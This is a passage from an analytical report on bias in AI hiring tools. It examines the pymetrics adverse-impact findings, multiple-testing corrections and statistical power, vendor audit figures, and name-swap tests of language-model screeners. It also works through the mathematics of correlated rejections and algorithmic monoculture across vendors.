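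Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study, funded by pymetrics, in which outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The new results are compatible with that finding, because a model can meet such a constraint on its training data and still produce a disparity later if the people who apply for the job differ from the people in that data.

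### How far the results apply

All of these figures come from one vendor, Pymetrics, and it is hard to guess whether résumé screening would produce larger or smaller disparities than its game-based tests. Résumés contain names, schools and addresses, which give a model more ways to infer race. But they also contain direct evidence of skills and experience, and a model that used this evidence properly might produce smaller disparities than one that relies on games. Other vendors' models could well be more biased, since Pymetrics worked to reduce bias and was confident enough to share its data.

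The records are also old, ending in December 2022, four months after Harver, a hiring-software company, acquired pymetrics. Some of the models are probably no longer in use, and the records don't cover any of the tools that vendors have since built on large language models. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what applicants encounter now.

Missing race data affect the counts and the percentages differently. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count applicants who did not state their race, or detect bias at positions where too few applicants stated it. This is convincing for the counts, and the true number of Black applicants who met a biased position was very likely above 36,921. It is less clear that the percentages are too low. Employers who let pymetrics ask about race may have paid more attention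 to fairness than those who did not, in which case the untested positions would be more biased. But the two groups of employers may also have differed in other ways, such as the country in which they were hiring, and no one can predict from the records how those differences would affect the percentages.

The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They did not need one to calculate adverse impact, which compares selection rates, but without one they could not tell whether a model wrongly marks down capable Black applicants or measures something useful that is unevenly distributed. Employers rarely have this evidence either, because they never see how the people they reject would have performed. Bana suggested to HRD that employers regularly let through a small random sample of applicants whom the model would have rejected, and track how they do. If these applicants do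 as well as the others, the model is filtering out good candidates for no reason.

The records omit applications to employers that did not use pymetrics, which is their most important limit for estimating how many applicants meet a biased model. The 30.7% therefore excludes any biased tools that Black applicants met elsewhere. The share of these same applicants who met at least one biased model anywhere during those four years was at least 30.7%, and probably much higher if other vendors' tools had similar problems.

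Other researchers cannot easily check the results. The agreement barred the team from sharing the data and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term. Their access ended on December 31, 2025. Their code is public, but anyone rerunning it would need the company to release the records again.

### What the company has said

Harver has not publicly answered the findings and did not respond to requests for comment from the Financial Times or from Lichtenberg. As of early December 2026, no public reply is known from the founders of pymetrics or from occupational psychologists, who design and validate hiring tests. Bommasani and colleagues thank Frida Polli, a pymetrics co-founder, among others, for help obtaining and understanding the data, but that does not mean she agrees with their conclusions.

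The closest thing to a company position is Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, a short public summary of the pymetrics bias audit. It explains that an outside firm, BABL AI, audits the tool every year under a New York City law, and describes the tools as legally compliant. It does not answer the study's finding that the same vendor's results looked acceptable when pooled but much worse when each position was examined separately.

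The company's best defence is probably that the alternatives might be worse. Traditional tests of cognitive ability often produce large racial gaps, and recruiters who read résumés have their own biases, so an employer that stopped using pymetrics might adopt a procedure that disadvantaged Black applicants more. The records can't confirm or refute this because they show how many applicants met a biased position, but not how those applicants would have fared under another kind of screening.

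## How the share of biased models is estimated, and how far estimates differ

Using the same records, Bommasani and colleagues find bias against Black applicants at 10.6% of tested pymetrics positions if they correct for having run hundreds of tests, and at 17.6% if they don't. If everyone sends ten applications and all models receive equal volumes, about 67% of applicants would meet at least one biased model at the lower rate and about 86% at the higher one. At the 10.6% rate, each person would have to send about seven more applications for the share to reach 86%.

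### Correcting for hundreds of tests

When a model treats two groups exactly alike, chance still produces a $z$ of at least 1.96 in one direction or the other about one time in 20, and half of those results go against Black applicants. If 772 positions each compared Black applicants with one other group and there were no real disparities, about 19 would reach the threshold against Black applicants by chance. The number at pymetrics could be higher, because the test compares Black applicants with whichever group did best, or lower, because the impact ratio must also be under 0.8.

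Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a standard method that limits the share of positive results that are due to chance. It has four steps:

1. Test every position and convert each $z$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model treated both groups alike. (The p-value has nothing to do with $p$, the share of biased models. A $z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.)
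2. Rank the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Give the position at rank $i$ out of $m$ a limit of $0.05 \times i/m$.
4. Find the lowest-ranked position whose p-value is within its limit, and count it and everything above it as significant.

The limits come from a rough estimate of how many positive results are false. With a cutoff of $t$, chance alone produces at most about $m \times t$ positive results. If $i$ positions pass the cutoff, the share of false results among them is at most about $m \times t / i$. To keep this share at or below 5%, $t$ can't exceed $0.05 \times i/m$.

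Here is how it works for ten hypothetical positions:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.21 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Six positions have p-values under 0.05, but only four remain significant after the correction. The position at rank 3 remains significant even though its p-value exceeds the limit for that rank, because the p-value at rank 4 is within its limit.

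Of the 82 pymetrics positions that still counted as biased against Black applicants after the correction, about four would be there by chance on average. If the researchers corrected each group's tests as one batch, the limit at rank 82 of 772 was 0.0053, so a position needed a $z$ of about 2.8 instead of 1.96. (The cutoff would be a little lower if other positions had significant gaps but ratios above 0.8.)

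The correction affected some groups much more than others. The number of positions counted as biased against Asian applicants fell from 75 to 47, while the number for Hispanic or Latino applicants fell from 46 to 6. The correction is strictest for groups with few small p-values, because having few of them keeps the significance cutoff low. A position that is no longer counted may still have a real disparity.

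Which count to use depends on the purpose. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC may choose to investigate employers whose positions show adverse impact. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary investigation, while a false negative would leave a real disparity in place. The corrected list is better for naming particular biased positions.

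### Why small positions escape

The correction removes false results, but it also makes the test miss more real disparities. Suppose a model recommends 58% of White applicants and 43.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The combined selection rate is 50.75% if the groups are equally large. Setting $z$ to 1.96 and solving for the number of applicants in each group gives:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.96^2 \times 0.5075 \times 0.4925}{0.145^2} = 91.3$$

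The position therefore needs 92 applicants per group, and even then the test would detect the bias only about half the time. If the model's long-run rates are 58% and 43.5%, the rates in any one sample of that size will differ from them, and the gap will often be too small to reach the threshold.

The next table gives the approximate power of the test, which is the chance that a position with these long-run rates shows adverse impact.

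| Applicants in each group | Power at $z$ of 1.96 | Power at $z$ of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 30% | 9% |
| 92 | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | 74% | 54% |
| 500 | 85% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 93% |

The test misses some of the largest positions because their measured ratio happens to be above 0.8. Lack of statistical significance is an obstacle only at smaller positions.

When one group is larger than the other, reaching a $z$ of 1.96 takes fewer members of the smaller group than it would if the groups were equal. White applicants outnumbered Black applicants at pymetrics by about four to one. At that ratio and the same two rates, 57 Black and 228 White applicants would be enough.

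Many positions probably had far fewer. The minimum of 30 applicants who had stated their race appears to count all races together. Nearly as many positions qualified for the test on Black applicants (772) as for the test on White applicants (877), which would be surprising if each position needed 30 applicants from the group being tested. A position with 20 White and 10 Black applicants could therefore qualify. If the model recommended 12 of the White applicants, $z$ would reach 1.96 only if it recommended two or fewer of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.33 or less. Positions like this add to the number tested but almost never to the number found biased, so they lower $p$.

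### How missed positions distort the application share

A small example shows how much a test that misses biased models with few applicants can overstate the average number of applicants biased models screen. Take 100 positions, half with 500 applicants from each group and half with 50. Five of the large positions and five of the small ones have a true ratio of 0.75, and the rest have a ratio of 1. The true $p$ and $q$ are both 10%.

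At a $z$ of 1.96, the test would detect an average of 4.25 of the five large biased positions and 1.5 of the five small ones. Leaving chance results aside, the measured $p$ would be 5.75% and the measured $q$ 8.0%. Both are too low, but $p$ is further off, so $q$ appears to be 1.4 times $p$ when the two are actually equal. An auditor who tested only the large positions would measure $p$ at 8.5%. Raising the minimum sample can therefore raise the measured $p$ even if no model changes.

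This could explain much of the difference between 10.6% and 25.9% at pymetrics. To explain all of it, at least 26% of the tested positions, or about 200, would need to have real disparities, and the corrected test would have missed about 120 of them. That is possible. The uncorrected test flagged 136 positions. If about 19 of those were chance results, it would have detected 117 of the 200, which is close to the power shown in the table for 100 to 120 applicants per group. Comparing the average gap between White and Black selection rates at positions with many applicants and at positions with few would help settle this, because a small sample adds noise to the average gap but doesn't systematically shrink it.

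### Inferring the true share from noisy tests

It is possible to estimate how many positions are biased without knowing which ones. Let $F$ be the share of positions that test positive, $w$ the chance that a biased position does so and $f$ the chance that an unbiased one does. Then:

$$F = p\,w + (1-p)f \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{F-f}{w-f}$$

For Black applicants at pymetrics, $F$ is 17.6% before correction. With $f$ at 2.5%, the estimated share of positions that were truly biased is 19% if average power is 80%, and 32% if it is 50%. The weakness of this method is that power depends on the size of the disparities, which is usually unknown.

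In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), an early version of their article *Reasonable Doubt* (2021), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters developed a way to learn this from the data. They use correspondence studies, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and vary details such as the applicant's name. A single vacancy gets too few applications to show whether that employer discriminates, but the pattern across many vacancies is informative.

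A simplified version of the idea uses two pairs of applications per job, each with one White and one Black name. For each pair, the researchers record a gap of 1 if only the White applicant gets a callback, −1 if only the Black applicant does, and 0 otherwise. Each recorded gap is the job's true gap, $d$, plus luck. The luck in one pair is unrelated to the luck in the other, so multiplying the two gaps and averaging over all jobs cancels it out and leaves the average of $d^2$. The average of $d$ itself is easy to measure. Together, they set a minimum for the share of jobs that treat the two names differently at all:

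$$P(d \neq 0) \geq \frac{(E[d])^2}{E[d^2]}$$

The minimum share of biased jobs is low when gaps vary a lot compared with their average, because a few jobs with very large gaps could produce the whole average gap. Kline and Walters use more applications per job and more detailed statistics on how the gaps vary, and conclude that most firms barely discriminate while a few discriminate very heavily.

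In the largest such experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

This experiment supports at least three different shares. Putting the average and the standard deviation into the formula above gives $2.1^2/(2.1^2+1.9^2)$, so at least 55% of companies treated the names differently, though in many cases the difference may have been tiny. Kline and colleagues could identify only 23 individual companies that did so, about a fifth of the total, while keeping the expected share of false results to 5%. Bommasani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that companies discriminated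 against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 7% is a best estimate or a minimum, but a minimum seems more plausible. If 7% of positions produced the whole average gap of 2.1 percentage points, the gap at those positions would average 30 points, even though employers in the experiment contacted only about a quarter of applicants. Smaller gaps at more positions could produce the same average.

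The similarity between the 7% and the 10.6% from pymetrics is probably a coincidence. The résumé experiment compares equally qualified applicants, so it isolates the effect of the name. The pymetrics test compares real applicants, who may differ in other ways, and flags only much larger gaps. Contact rates in the experiment were about 23 to 25%, which suggests an average impact ratio of around 0.92, well above 0.8. Some of the 108 employers presumably used human screeners, so the 7% is not a share of biased models.

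### Warden AI's figure for many vendors

*State of AI Bias in Talent Acquisition* (2025), a report by Warden AI, which sells bias audits, estimates that 15% of AI hiring systems fail standard fairness tests. The figure covers tools from many vendors and is based on more than 150 audits and over a million test samples.

The company's chief executive, Jeff Pole, explained the test in an episode of a recruitment podcast, Sowash's *Bias* (2025). A system fails if its impact ratio is below a fairness threshold (presumably 0.8) for at least one protected group. The 15% is therefore hard to compare with $p$, which concerns bias against one particular group. If an audit covered five groups and each had an independent 3% chance of a failing ratio, about 14% of systems would fail for at least one. If all the failures instead affected the same group, $p$ for that group would be 15%.

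A different test of the audited systems gives a much lower figure. Whippy, one of Warden AI's clients, describes one method that compares outcomes between groups and another that changes a single characteristic of a candidate to see whether the result changes. HRreview's *AI hiring tools outperform humans on fairness metrics, study shows* reports that 85% of models produced fair outcomes between groups, while 95% remained consistent when the auditors altered names and similar signals, so 15% failed the first test and 5% failed the second. A tool can easily pass the second and fail the first, for example by rewarding a qualification that is less common in one group.

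It is unclear how many vendors the 15% covers. Warden AI lists "100+ HR tech vendors" beside its 150 audits, but these may not be the vendors it audited. *The data is in* (Belisle, 2025), a blog post for one of the companies that contributed to the study, lists more than 100 public transparency reports from vendors as a separate source from the audits. The number of distinct systems is also uncertain. Warden AI re-tests its clients' tools regularly, so the same system could appear more than once among the audits.

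The 15% figure is probably too low for the whole market, because these systems are not a random sample. Pole said that the data combine customers' audits with others that Warden AI found online, and that most of its customers are vendors who want to reassure their own clients. Vendors are less likely to buy an audit if they expect to fail it, and less likely to publish one they have failed. Warden AI also has a commercial interest in saying that most tools pass but that buyers should check them.

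Pole said that 95% of the audits covered only sex and race, so bias by age or disability would usually not show up. The available data are also sometimes insufficient for certain groups, according to *Warden AI*, the service's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Ogbanufe (2026), in *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance*, found that missing demographic data in audit reports published under New York City's law ranged from under 3% to over 50%.

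Warden AI's comparison with human recruiters is weaker than its count of failures because the result depends on which human studies are included. Warden AI gives AI systems an average fairness score of 0.94 and human-led hiring 0.67, basing the human score on a blend of academic and industry studies. The experiment by Kline and colleagues suggests a Black-to-White callback ratio of about 0.92 at large US employers, some of which used software. An older experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, found that White names got 50% more callbacks than Black names, which is a ratio of 0.67.

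### Language models and matched résumés

Some vendors now build on general-purpose language models, and researchers have tested many of these directly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports tests of 14 models that eight companies released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job adverts. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

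Of the 14 models tested, one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names, by 2.12 percentage points. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. By this test, 7% of the models were biased against Black applicants and 64% against White applicants.

As at pymetrics, the number of models counted as biased depends on the correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests and is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg. Seven models count as biased against White applicants under Bonferroni, and eight would under Benjamini-Hochberg.

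Adding the four-fifths rule makes a much bigger difference, because none of the 14 models would then count as biased on race. The lowest ratio, calculated from the published callback rates, is about 0.93. With 24,024 pairs per model, the experiment can detect gaps of less than half a percentage point, so differences far too small to breach the rule are still statistically significant.

The results for gender are similar. Of 13 models tested, ten favoured women, one favoured men and two showed no significant gap. Only Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had a ratio under 0.8, at about 0.79 for men.

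Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, which is plausible but rests on a single model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also describe that model's racial gap of 2.12 points as larger than the 1.6-point gap Kline and colleagues found within employers. It was smaller in relative terms, because GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for 91% of candidates, which makes the ratio between the two groups' rates about 0.98.

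The choice of comparison can also change the result for a single model. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White names for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but the same model was the most biased of those tested in *FAIRE* (2025). On average, it scored Black and Asian résumés 0.35 and 0.36 lower, apparently compared with the original résumés, and it scored the versions for every racial group below the originals. The two findings are compatible if the White versions lost about as much as the Black ones. Every model in *FAIRE* had some gap, so counting any gap as bias would make the share of biased models 100%.

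*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also compared named résumés with a nameless version. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. By that test, a model can be biased against every group at once. An impact ratio can't show this, because the most-selected group always has a ratio of 1.

These experiments all test general-purpose models with researchers' own prompts, not the products that vendors sell. A vendor's instructions, extra training and choice of cutoff could widen or narrow the gaps. Gao and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the OpenAI models that offered it. Experiments with matched résumés also miss bias that arises from real differences between groups, such as the schools people attended.

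### What each estimate counts

Averaging the figures would not produce a better estimate of $p$. A system in Warden AI's data may serve hundreds of positions, while Bommasani and colleagues count each position separately, so one biased tool could add one case to Warden AI's total and hundreds to theirs. Only the pymetrics figures include the number of applications from each group, which is needed to calculate $q$.

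| Source | What it counts | Test | Share biased | Obstacle to pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | 772 positions, against Black applicants | Ratio under 0.8 and significant | 17.6% before correction, 10.6% after | One vendor; low power at small positions |
| Kline and colleagues | Positions at 108 large US employers, against Black names | Inference from callbacks | 7%, possibly a minimum | Includes human decisions; no four-fifths rule |
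| Kline and colleagues | The employers themselves, against Black names | Significant gap at 5% false discovery rate | About 21% | Counts companies, not positions or models |
| Warden AI | Audited hiring systems, against at least one group | Ratio under a threshold | 15% | Several groups combined; self-selected sample |
| Warden AI | Audited hiring systems | Result changes with names or similar signals | 5% | Misses disparities that arise in other ways |
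| Gao and colleagues | 14 language models, by race | Significant gap between names | 7% against Black names, 64% against White names | Not vendors' products; detects tiny gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | The same 14 models, by race | Ratio under 0.8 | 0% | Not vendors' products; only names differ |
| *FAIRE* | Language models, by race | Any gap in scores | 100% | No minimum size for a gap |

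## One vendor or many: how shared models change who is exposed

Two markets can have the same share of biased models, the same share of applications screened by those models, and the same number of applications per job seeker, yet expose very different numbers of people. In one market, most of a group's applicants might meet a biased model once or twice, while in the other a small minority meet one every time they apply. The difference depends on how often a person's applications go to the same vendor, or to separate models that behave alike.

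### The average number of biased encounters

Suppose every member of a group sends $k$ applications, and a share $q$ of all those applications go to models biased against the group. Pick one member at random and let $X_i$ be 1 if that person's $i$-th application goes to a biased model and 0 if it does not. The person's number of biased encounters is $N = X_1 + \dots + X_k$. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so:

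$$E[N] = E[X_1] + \dots + E[X_k] = kq$$

This holds even if early applications go to biased models more often than late ones, because $q$ is the mean of the $k$ averages. It also holds however strongly the applications are correlated, because the proof doesn't assume independence. For example, if 1,000 people send ten applications each and $q$ is 10%, then 1,000 of the 10,000 applications go to biased models, which is an average of one per person no matter who sent them.

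Correlation does change how unevenly the encounters fall. If each application has the same chance $q$ of going to a biased model, and any two of a person's applications have correlation $\rho$, the variance of $N$ is:

$$\text{Var}(N) = kq(1-q)\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]$$

With ten applications, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 makes the variance ten times as large and leaves the average where it was.

Suppose a market has ten vendors of equal size. One sells only models biased against the group, and the other nine sell none. Everyone applies ten times, so applicants meet a biased model once on average. If each application goes through a random vendor, the independent formula gives a reach of 65%, and those who meet a biased model meet one 1.5 times on average. If each person's ten applications all go through the same vendor, only 10% of people meet a biased model, but they meet one all ten times.

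### When applications are partly correlated

Most job searches presumably fall somewhere in between. Someone looking for graduate jobs in banking may meet the same two or three vendors over and over, with an occasional new one. A standard way to describe this is the beta-binomial model, in which each person has their own chance of meeting a biased model per application. These chances vary between people according to a beta distribution with mean $q$, and a person's applications are independent once their own chance is fixed. The probability of meeting no biased model in $k$ applications is then:

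$$P(N=0) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{b+i}{a+b+i} \quad\text{with}\quad a = \frac{q(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad b = \frac{(1-q)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

If $q$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 0.2, then $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 3.6. The first three of the ten factors are 0.9, 0.92 and 0.933, and the last is 0.969. Each is the chance that the next application goes to an unbiased model, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise because a person who has met no biased model so far probably has a below-average chance of meeting one. Their product is 0.573, so reach is about 43%.

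| Correlation ($\rho$) | Average biased encounters | Reach | Average among those who met any | Met five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 43% | 2.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 9% |
| 1 (one vendor per person) | 1 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.2, an applicant whose first application went to a biased model has a 28% chance of meeting one again on the next application, compared with 10% if there were no correlation.

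Reach can make a concentrated market look better than it is. The market in the bottom row has by far the lowest reach, but it has as many biased encounters as the others, and the people who meet its biased vendor never get an unbiased assessment. Anyone who publishes reach should also publish a measure of repeated exposure, such as the share of applicants who met five or more biased models.

Reach can still differ when the correlation and the average are the same. Suppose each person has a "home" vendor that handles about 45% of their applications, and the rest go to random vendors. The correlation is again 0.2 and the average is one, but reach is 49% instead of 43%. No public data show which pattern is closer to the truth, or what $\rho$ is for real applicants.

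A real vendor's models are also less uniform than those in the example. At pymetrics, about one tested position in ten was biased against Black applicants, so someone who applied only through pymetrics could easily meet both biased and unbiased models. Using a single vendor raises $\rho$ only to the extent that its models share biases.

### Counting failures across vendors

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, introduced a way to study each person's outcomes across all the available systems. They make a grid with one row per person and one column per system, mark each failure, and look for rows in which every system failed. In their example, three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten great candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If each rejects a different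 pair, with no overlap, all ten get at least two offers, even though each company's error rate is the same in both cases.

The researchers applied this to commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++, which analysed text, speech or images of faces. They compared three systems on each of 11 datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If errors were independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings (the product of the three rates), but they all failed on 12.9%. On all 11 datasets, joint failures were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

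Improving one system did little to help the people whom all three systems failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of its improvement came from cases that the other two also got wrong, though these made up 27% of the cases it could have fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's text system corrected 78 of these shared errors but created 78 new ones.

None of these systems screened job applicants, so the results show only that products from competing companies can fail on the same cases. People can also fail alike. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatology models with two dermatologists on 656 skin images, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did.

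### Rejection by every position at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues later used the same method on the pymetrics records. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told Smith that algorithmic monoculture occurs when the same algorithm dominates a sector. She said a weaker, more typical form occurs when algorithms made in similar ways from similar data make similar decisions. The pymetrics records contain some of both forms.

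The 42 models that screened applicants at more than one company linked 142 pairs of employers. This may be an undercount, because the same model may have had different ID numbers at different employers. Still, very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so shared models explain little of what follows.

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of its games were the same for every position, so someone who applied again within that time usually took no new test. Two models that weighted the features similarly would then produce similar results for that applicant, even though pymetrics had trained them for different employers.

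Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is rejected from every position they applied to. Based on the published counts, this happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions (about 3,600 people) and 4% of those who applied to ten (about 21 people). The 4% is a rough figure because the count is so small.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated how often they would occur if each decision were independent. Instead of asking how often positions X, Y and Z all reject the same person, they asked how often X, Y and Z would reject three different people picked at random from their applicants. If position $j$ rejects a share $r_j$ of its applicants, the baseline for one applicant's set of positions is:

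$$P(\text{rejected by all } k) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

They then averaged this over the sets of positions people had actually applied to. If every position rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and under 0.02% for ten. The true baseline is somewhat higher because some positions were much stricter than others. The observed rate was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

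Those results could arise because some people applied only for jobs that did not suit them. To test this, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, which produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models, or about 11%.

Nobody applies to 495 positions, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models that had screened at least one of the same applicants as the models that person had actually met. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew $k$ models at random from each list. The systemic rejection rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

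The figure of 25 is less precise than it looks, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. It is also an average over everyone in the sample. The least successful applicant would still have had about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models if they were drawn at random from the 495. Bommasani and colleagues also note that some positions share a model, so an applicant might need more than 25 applications to encounter 25 models.

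### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues checked their baseline against the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent fictitious applications to large US employers, and found that the baseline fit well. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Among those with four, 28.9% heard from none, compared with a predicted 33.3%. A statistical test found no significant difference overall. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by one central vendor.

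This evidence is weaker than it appears. Kline and colleagues generally did not send the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they matched on 11 characteristics, including name, race, gender, age over 40 and club memberships, even if the addresses differed. Kline and colleagues had also designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the characteristics under test, so employers had little other reason to agree about whom to reject.

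Differences among applicants can produce systemic rejection on their own. Suppose half of applicants are strong and face a 30% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and face a 70% chance. Every employer decides separately, with no shared software. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline for four applications is 6%, but all four employers reject 12% of applicants. For ten applications, the baseline is 0.1% and the true rate is 1.4%. An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that a shared vendor caused it.

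The two datasets differ in other ways, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Kline and colleagues applied only for entry-level jobs in the United States, whereas the pymetrics positions went up to director level and London was the most common city among applicants. Employers in the experiment contacted about a quarter of applicants, while pymetrics models passed about half. The baseline adjusts for this difference in rates, but not for the other differences. Sarah Bana, another of the researchers, told Smith that their paper contains no causal evidence.

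A better comparison would follow real people who applied to similar jobs through unrelated vendors, or through none. Without that comparison, the best conclusion is that pymetrics applicants faced correlated rejections, and that similar models, reused game results and real differences between applicants probably all contributed.

### Correlated errors in language models from different companies

Employers that use different vendors may still reject the same applicants, because different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

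The researchers also asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company added only about 0.02, an effect not clearly distinguishable from zero. More accurate models had more correlated errors.

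The 0.65 figure probably overstates how much models share mistakes. Every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so if the human misjudged a résumé, all the models appear to make the same mistake. Errors in the human ratings don't explain why models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company, which is the more important result for an employer choosing a vendor.

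The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each use a model picked at random, about 20% get none. If the 20 firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would get none. Using a variety of models removed most of the systemic rejection in this simulation but left far more than independent ranking would. Some of the remaining rejections may be reasonable, since some résumés may have been a poor fit for the job.

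These models date from 2024 or earlier, and vendors can now build on much more capable ones. If correlation between models has kept rising with accuracy, newer models may agree with each other even more.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Some questions are harder than others, and two unrelated models will tend to fail on the hard ones together. Jo and colleagues re-analysed the multiple-choice data with a model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right depends on the model's ability $\theta_j$, the item's difficulty $d_i$ and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, $a_i$:

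$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and a higher $d_i$ means an easier item. Adjusting for difficulty in this way greatly reduced the correlations between models, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That does not settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent.

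In hiring, a "difficult item" is a weak applicant. The pymetrics data alone cannot separate the effect of applicants' quality from that of quirks the models share, because any estimate of quality based on the models' scores would include those quirks. Separating them requires an outside measure of quality, which Bommasani and colleagues did not have. Whether weakness or a shared quirk caused the rejections may not matter much to the applicant, since, as Toups and colleagues point out, failure everywhere can mean unemployment whatever the cause. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether more vendors would help, because adding vendors does not make a weak application stronger.

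### Rejecting the same people is different from bias against the same group

Systemic rejection concerns individuals, while adverse impact concerns groups, and either can occur without the other. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants all apply to the same five positions, and all five models reject the same 40 people from each group. Those 80 people are rejected from every position, but the impact ratio at each position is 1 because both groups have the same selection rate.

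Suppose two models each recommend 58% of White applicants and 43% of Black applicants, but choose at random within each group. Both are biased against Black applicants, but knowing that the first model rejected a particular Black applicant doesn't help predict whether the second will.

In the beta-binomial model, $\rho$ describes how often a person's applications go to models that disadvantage their group. The 10% and 4% systemic rejection rates at pymetrics describe how often models agree about a person, so they can't be used to estimate $\rho$.

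In tests on standard fairness datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that models that shared training data were more likely to fail the same cases, and that this effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Group effects also occur. In the dermatology comparison by Toups and colleagues, both models failed on images of the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and on images of the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The two dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

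Nobody has published a comparison of different vendors' hiring models that shows whether they are biased against the same groups. The nearest evidence comes from general-purpose language models. In the name experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, most models favoured Black names and most favoured women, so models from different companies tended to share the same biases. The gaps were mostly small, though, and the racial ones ran in the opposite direction to those at pymetrics.

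Custom-built models might plausibly overlap more, though this is untested. If several vendors train their models on the current staff of similar employers, and those staff come mainly from the same groups, the models could all learn to favor the same kind of applicant.

A group's exposure depends heavily on whether vendors are biased against the same group. Imagine five groups of equal size and ten vendors that handle equal numbers of applications, each biased against exactly one group. If the biases are spread evenly, two vendors are biased against each group, $q$ is 20% for everyone, and reach after five independent applications is 67%. If all ten vendors are biased against the same group, reach is 100% for that group from the first application and zero for the other four. An audit that recorded only whether each vendor was biased against at least one group, as Warden AI's count of failures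 does, would give the same result in both markets.

### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without jobs?

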